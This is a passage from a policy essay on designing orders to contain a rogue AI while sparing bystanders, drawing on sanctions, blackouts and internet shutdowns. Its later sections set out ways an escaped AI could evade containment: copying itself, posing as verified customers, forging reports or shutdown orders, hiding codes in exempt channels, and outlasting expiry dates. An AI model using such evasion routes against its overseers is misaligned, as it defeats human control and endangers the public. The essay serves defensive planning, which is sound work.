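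A better rule would judge each service by what happens to people if it stops for an hour, a day or a week. If officials assess services before a crisis, small providers have time to apply. During a crisis, officials would have to rely on whoever contacted them, and would miss people who had no connection, such as a patient with a heart monitor.

Neither Russia nor Iran tried basing its list of approved services on need, so their experience shows the problem but not whether such a list would solve it. California had a register of people with medical needs before its power shutoffs, but the register missed many of them. A list based on need would also have to be tested, for instance by limiting a hospital that volunteers to approved services for an afternoon and seeing which of its systems stopped working.

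## What the cases share, where they differ, and how a containment order could be designed

The earlier cases suggest several ways to protect bystanders besides a list of services that stay connected. The table compares only the deliberate cut-offs, because accidental blackouts and computer failures had no target.

| Case | Target | System cut | Duration | Who suffered | Exemptions | Who or what escaped the burden |
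|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq embargo | Saddam Hussein's government | Nearly all foreign trade | 1990–2003 | Ordinary Iraqis, through hunger and broken services | Medicine from the start; oil sales to pay for food from late 1996 | The ruling circle, which made money from the embargo |
| Al-Barakaat | A company suspected of funding terrorism | Money transfers, phones, internet | Months, until rivals took over | Families living on remittances; phone users | None at first | A Somali Islamist group, which apparently found other channels |
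| No-IP | About 20,000 malicious names | 23 internet domains | Up to a week | Owners of 1.8 million websites and devices | A filter for harmless names, which failed | Unknown |
| Rusal | Oleg Deripaska | Trade with his aluminium company | 296 days | Metal buyers; other shareholders | Licences, repeatedly extended | Rusal's plants, which stayed open |
| California, October 2019 | Power lines that might start fires | Electricity | Hours to days | Homes and firms, especially people with medical equipment | None | A high-voltage line that stayed on and started a fire |
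| Afghanistan | Taliban leaders | Aid, reserves, foreign bank links | Since August 2021 | Households and traders | Aid from September 2021; most trade from February 2022 | The Taliban in part, since they still collect taxes |
| Russia | Ukrainian drones | Mobile internet | Repeatedly since 2025 | People who rely on unlisted services | More than 900 approved services | Popular or officially backed services |
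| Iran | Nationwide protests | Internet and phones | Weeks from 8 January 2026 | Most of the population | Few at first | Approved users, once service began to return |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign users | Two AI models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | All customers of both models | Some infrastructure operators, from 26 June | Users of other models with similar abilities |

In nearly every case, the system served far more people than the government or company wanted to target. Exemptions tended to come after the harm had started, and people with influence or an alternative supplier fared best. The cases differ too much in length and severity to rank by harm.

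The last row is the only one about AI. The government was worried about a jailbreak that got Fable to find software flaws, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in reporting that, but if the report is right, the order took access away from a great many people and did little to hinder attackers.

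### Where containment differs from sanctions

Containment aims almost entirely to constrain the target, which is only one of the purposes of sanctions. Some governments have also hoped that hardship from sanctions would turn a population against its rulers. But a town without electricity has no influence over a rogue AI, so the suffering of bystanders can't help to contain it.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that threatening sanctions is more effective than imposing them, because the target may give in first. But threatening a rogue AI would probably only warn it, unless it could be deterred. Banks, phone companies and families would probably behave in much the same way whoever the target was, so the lessons about them carry over better.

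A ruler who loses 99% of his money is in serious trouble, but an AI that loses 99% of its copies may recover quickly by copying itself again. Suppose responders delete 990 of 1,000 copies. If the remaining ten double in number every hour, there will be 1,280 after seven hours. A shortage of computers would slow this growth, but partial success is still less useful against an AI than against a ruler. International cooperation matters more, because an AI can use computers in any country that doesn't take part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that an AI confined to data centres would be fairly simple to shut down, but that it is doubtful anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

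People under sanctions use front companies to pose as legitimate customers. A rogue AI could do this faster and on a larger scale, and in the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, it works through the account of a customer whose identity has already been verified. Checking who owns an account is therefore not enough to protect an exemption. An AI could also invent reports of dying patients to get a shutdown lifted, so officials would have even more reason to have outsiders check the figures than they did with Iraq's false survey data.

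Officials trying to contain a rogue AI would also have less time than those imposing sanctions. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after an AI escapes and before it sets up backup copies, so closing a few accounts in the first hour might achieve more than closing a region the next day. Officials can act that quickly only if they have prepared the order and its exemptions beforehand.

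Finally, it is hard to tell when containment has succeeded. Officials can see whether a government under sanctions has handed over a suspect, but a rogue AI that goes quiet may be gone or only dormant. The evidence that harm grows the longer a restriction lasts is as relevant to AI as to sanctions, but officials will find it harder to act on that evidence if they cannot confirm that containment has worked.

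### Design choices and the cases behind them

Existing law offers little help with this. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when service may resume.

The table lists nine choices that could make a containment order less harmful, each with a case that suggests it.

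| Design choice | Case behind it | Tried with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Map who depends on the system | Al-Barakaat: officials knew where its offices were, but not who relied on them | No |
| Cut the narrowest target that would stop the AI | No-IP: a seizure aimed at about 20,000 names disabled millions | Partly: OpenAI shut down its agents in steps |
| Exempt functions as well as named organisations | Afghanistan: licences for aid left out ordinary trade | Partly: Mythos 5 returned first to infrastructure operators |
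| Keep verified, low-bandwidth channels for essential services | Iran, June 2025: web pages loaded, but remote logins failed | No |
| Protect operators who act in good faith | Afghanistan: banks refused lawful payments | No |
| Give notice where it is safe | California: about 50,000 customers lost power without warning | No |
| Set an expiry date | Al-Barakaat: the main companies stayed on the US list until 2020 | No |
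| Have outsiders measure the harm | Iraq: false survey data went unchallenged for years | No |
| Offer appeal and compensation | Al-Barakaat: its American agents had no procedure for clearing their names | No |

Seven of the nine are inferences from other fields that nobody has tested on AI. The other two have had only a partial test, because OpenAI's agents were on the company's own research machines and Mythos 5 was not a rogue AI.

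#### Choosing what to cut

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent: the model, the connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Interrupting any one of them leaves something running. The agent may find another tool if it loses one, or restart elsewhere if its server goes down. Messages and payments it has already sent will still arrive.

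Several small cuts at once might therefore work better than a single large one. Suppose an agent is draining hospitals' bank accounts. Within the same minute, the payment company could block it, the cloud company could shut down its server and the model's developer could refuse its requests, all without disrupting service for their other customers.

The difficulty is getting the companies to act together. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez proposes that everyone whose help might be needed agree to a binding plan before the AI goes into use.

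A narrow order also has to define its targets by something the company can check. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions on one region of a country work less well than sanctions on the whole country, because companies find regional sanctions hard to apply. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when it could not check its users' nationality. Companies can identify an account number or a server address much more easily, so an order that names accounts is less likely to end up affecting every user.

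The tools to cut off a rogue AI without cutting off much else may not exist when officials need them. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In 35 of them, an autonomous system kept running, and a way to stop it could have been set up but was missing. The missing element was technical in 30 of these cases and legal in the other five. Only six of the 30 systems were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles or robots, so this is thin evidence about rogue software. It still suggests that a law giving officials the power to stop an AI agent should also require companies to build the means to do so.

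#### Keeping essential services connected

Two weeks after the June order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that there were more than 100 of them, including large corporations and government agencies. The exemption was defined by function, but in practice it depended on a list that the government had approved, so an organisation that defended a small town's waterworks would have had to come to the government's attention to be included.

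A containment order could exempt a function such as "sending ambulances" and also limit how the exempt service communicates. An ambulance dispatcher can do its most important work with short messages giving an address, the type of emergency and the vehicle assigned. A low-bandwidth channel, which carries very little data per second, would be enough for that but would make it hard for an AI to copy itself out. Suppose the AI's files take up 500 gigabytes, or 4 trillion bits:

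- At 1 billion bits per second, a fast business connection, copying them takes about 67 minutes.
- At 10,000 bits per second, it takes almost 13 years.

A slow channel would not stop the AI from giving orders to copies already outside, because a message of 1,000 characters would get through in under a second. The channel could therefore accept only messages in a fixed format, such as a street address chosen from a list. The AI might still hide a code in its choice of addresses, but it could send much less that way, and a person could phone to check that the addresses were real.

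The exempt service would have to prove its identity in a way the AI can't copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and freelance work sites to slow a rogue AI's spread. For a hospital, a visit from an engineer who knows the staff might be safer than a password. Shutdown orders need authentication too, because a forged one could turn off a hospital. Perez warns that a system that obeys "whoever plausibly asks" is easy to hijack.

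Operators also need some protection in case an exempt service they keep running turns out to be the AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide a little. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a company's good-faith efforts when setting a penalty, and a minor violation that the company corrected within 30 days would not count. That might not reassure a cautious lawyer, with up to $20 million a day at stake. A firm promise not to punish companies that followed the agreed checks would be clearer.

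#### Warning people and ending the order

Advance notice is risky because the AI may read it and act before the shutdown, as the Taliban did when they used a thirty-day warning to move money. But much of what people need to know is not secret. A government could tell hospitals years in advance what a shutdown would involve, what would stay connected and whom to phone. During an incident, it would then need to make only a brief call to a few people, and could warn everyone else once the shutdown had begun.

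Perez thinks every order should state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. It should also set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that they are met. The June order did not adequately explain its reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company restored Fable after training a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, so some of the harm to users continued after the order ended.

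An expiry date could help a rogue AI that waits for it. The date should therefore force officials to review the evidence, without automatically restoring every service. They could also restore service in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests starting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and thinks it may be possible to bring back electricity while networks stay disconnected. Restoring electricity first also makes sense for the public, because a household is usually much safer without internet than without power.

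Someone independent should count the people harmed while the order is in force. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public reports to the government from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might not be able to use them to work out the damage afterwards. The count could draw on paper logs from hospitals and ambulance stations, which would be harder for an AI to alter than digital records.

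Both the company that receives the order and the people who lose service should be able to appeal. A clinic would benefit most from a phone line to someone who can grant a temporary exemption within the hour. Because an AI could flood the line with fake requests, the people answering it would have to call the clinic back on a number they already had on file.

Compensation comes too late to save lives, but it would help a small firm survive a shutdown ordered for everyone else's benefit. It would also give the agency that pays a reason to keep the order narrow, much as California's rule on lost revenue did for its electricity companies. But an agency worried about its budget might act too late. Paying from a separate national fund would reduce that risk but also weaken the incentive to keep the order narrow.

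### An invented example: the cloud region

Suppose a rogue AI is running in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company sells as one location. The region has 4,000 customers, including a hospital group that keeps its patient records there and an emergency dispatcher whose ambulance service covers three million people. Engineers have found three accounts that the AI uses and suspect there are more. Officials expect the cut-off to last a day. All the numbers are invented.

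Without its software, the dispatcher has to work with phones and paper. If 100 callers that day have time-critical emergencies and the delay kills one in 20, five people die. The hospital group has 3,000 inpatients, and losing the records kills one in 1,000, or three people. Two more die because smaller customers, such as a firm that passes on alarms from heart monitors, are offline. Closing the whole region therefore kills ten people.

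Exempting the dispatcher and the hospital group should save eight of the ten. But the hospitals' login system belongs to a small supplier that nobody thought to exempt, and one patient dies before staff find a workaround. Closing the region with these exemptions therefore kills three people, while closing only the three known accounts kills nobody.

The AI may survive any of these measures, for example by having sent a copy elsewhere already. Suppose the chance that it escapes is 5% if officials close the region, 8% if they allow the exemptions, and 30% if they close only the known accounts. Then:

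expected deaths = deaths from the measure + chance of escape × deaths if the AI escapes

The last three columns show the result for an AI that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people if it escaped.

| Measure | Deaths from the measure | Chance of escape | AI would kill 10 | AI would kill 100 | AI would kill 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the region | 10 | 5% | 10.5 | 15 | 60 |
| Close it with exemptions | 3 | 8% | 3.8 | 11 | 83 |
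| Close the named accounts | 0 | 30% | 3 | 30 | 300 |

Which measure causes the fewest deaths depends on how many people the escaped AI would kill. Closing the named accounts is best if it would kill fewer than about 14 people, closing the region with exemptions is best between about 14 and about 233, and closing the whole region without exemptions is best above that.

A catastrophic AI might threaten far more than 233 people, but whether it is better to close everything still depends on how easily the AI could escape through the exemptions. Suppose the dispatcher and the hospitals may use only slow, fixed-format channels. This restriction causes one more death, for a total of four, but lowers the chance of escape to 5.1%. Closing the whole region is then better only if the escaped AI would kill more than 6,000 people. Preparing a tighter exemption could therefore matter more than any argument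 on the day about whether to allow one.

The example makes the choice look easier than it would be. Engineers can roughly estimate deaths from a shutdown using past outages, but nobody has comparable evidence about an AI's chance of escaping. The ranking can change if the estimate of that chance is off by two or three percentage points.

### Every exemption is a possible way out

An AI needs only one open route to evade containment. If it knows that officials will never disconnect hospitals, a hospital is the obvious place to hide, and the exemption could put patients in more danger by giving the AI a reason to break in. Exemptions also tend to grow, as Russia's list did, because each excluded group can cite one that was exempted. Someone who expects an escaped AI to kill thousands of people can therefore reasonably reject all exemptions.

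However, refusing every exemption doesn't guarantee a sealed region. A doctor who needs a patient's allergy record may connect the hospital's server through a mobile phone, creating a connection that nobody is monitoring. Officials may also delay a shutdown they know will kill patients, and the delay could help the AI more than an exemption would. If the alarm turns out to be false, the deaths from refused exemptions will have served no purpose.

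Much of this disagreement is about how much an exemption adds to the existing risk. If the AI has copies in ten countries, keeping one dispatcher online adds almost no risk. If all its copies are in one building, the dispatcher's connection might be its only way out. This suggests that exemptions should be narrowest at the start and widen later.

That timing would suit many bystanders too. A hospital can work from paper for an hour and a pharmacy can usually wait a day, but emergency calls cannot wait. Officials could cut everything except emergency calls for the first hour, then reconnect other services in the order their backups would run out. The idea is untested, and it would fail if responders needed longer than an hour to find the AI.

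Officials would face fewer of these choices if essential services could manage without a connection. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. They would also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

This matters most when the hospital relies on the rogue AI itself. If the dispatcher's software uses the same model to decide which caller is in most danger, no exemption can help, because officials have to stop the model that the dispatcher needs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would prevent this at the design stage by requiring that an AI's deployment never create a dependency that blocks a safe shutdown. The dispatcher could meet that requirement by keeping an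 older ranking system ready and using it for one shift a month.

Some of the harm will remain whatever officials do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people and other systems may already have acted on an AI's output by the time someone switches it off. If the AI changed the doses in a hospital's records, disconnecting it would leave the wrong doses in place, and staff would need a clean copy before they could rely on the records again. An exemption that restored access to the altered records might do more harm than the shutdown.

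### A decision rule from the law of armed conflict

Armies have long had to decide how much harm to bystanders is acceptable when they disable a target. In this respect the law of armed conflict fits containment better than sanctions do, since an attack on a radar station is meant to stop it working rather than to change a government's decisions.

Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Its rule of precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this law, stresses that the ban on excessive harm is absolute, so an army can't excuse a disproportionate attack by saying that nothing gentler was feasible (ICRC 2020).

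In the cloud region case, officials would apply precaution first. If slow channels for the dispatcher and the hospitals are ready, officials must use them unless doing so would defeat the purpose of closing the region. If nobody has prepared any, officials still have to ask whether closing the region would do excessive harm, and if it would, they may not close it.

The invented numbers show how a planner might judge whether harm is excessive. Closing the whole region kills seven more people than closing it with ordinary exemptions, and lowers the chance of escape by three percentage points. If the escaped AI would kill 100 people, that reduction saves three lives on average, so the extra harm is plainly excessive. If the AI would kill 1,000, the reduction saves 30 lives on average, and the extra harm is easier to defend. This method compares the harm with what the measure would achieve, which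 avoids the main weakness of Gruetzemacher's damage threshold.

The words "concrete and direct" are also useful because they would require officials to explain what a particular measure would do to a particular AI. That would make it hard to justify a deadly blackout by multiplying a tiny chance of human extinction by eight billion lives. A critic might reply that nobody will have concrete evidence of the worst threats in time. This is a real drawback, but without the rule officials could justify almost any shutdown.

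Planners would also need to decide how far to trace the harm. Some lawyers argue that an attacker must count foreseeable knock-on effects, such as deaths in a hospital after an attack on the power station that supplies it. Containment planners should count these effects too, because they would probably cause most of the deaths. Mapping who depends on a system would help planners foresee more of them.

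The law of war is a limited model for containment orders. It applies to armed conflict, and a government that closes a data centre in its own country is normally not fighting one. It also accepts civilian deaths that most people would not accept from their own government in peacetime, so it works better as a minimum standard than as a complete one. Rules on compensation, appeals and expiry dates would have to come from ordinary law.

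Neither rule gives a number for "excessive", so somebody has to judge, probably in a hurry and with poor information. A containment law could name that person in advance and require them to write down, before the cut, how many people they expect the cut to harm and what they expect it to achieve. A reviewer could then compare the estimate with the independent count, which would give the next official some evidence to base a judgment on.
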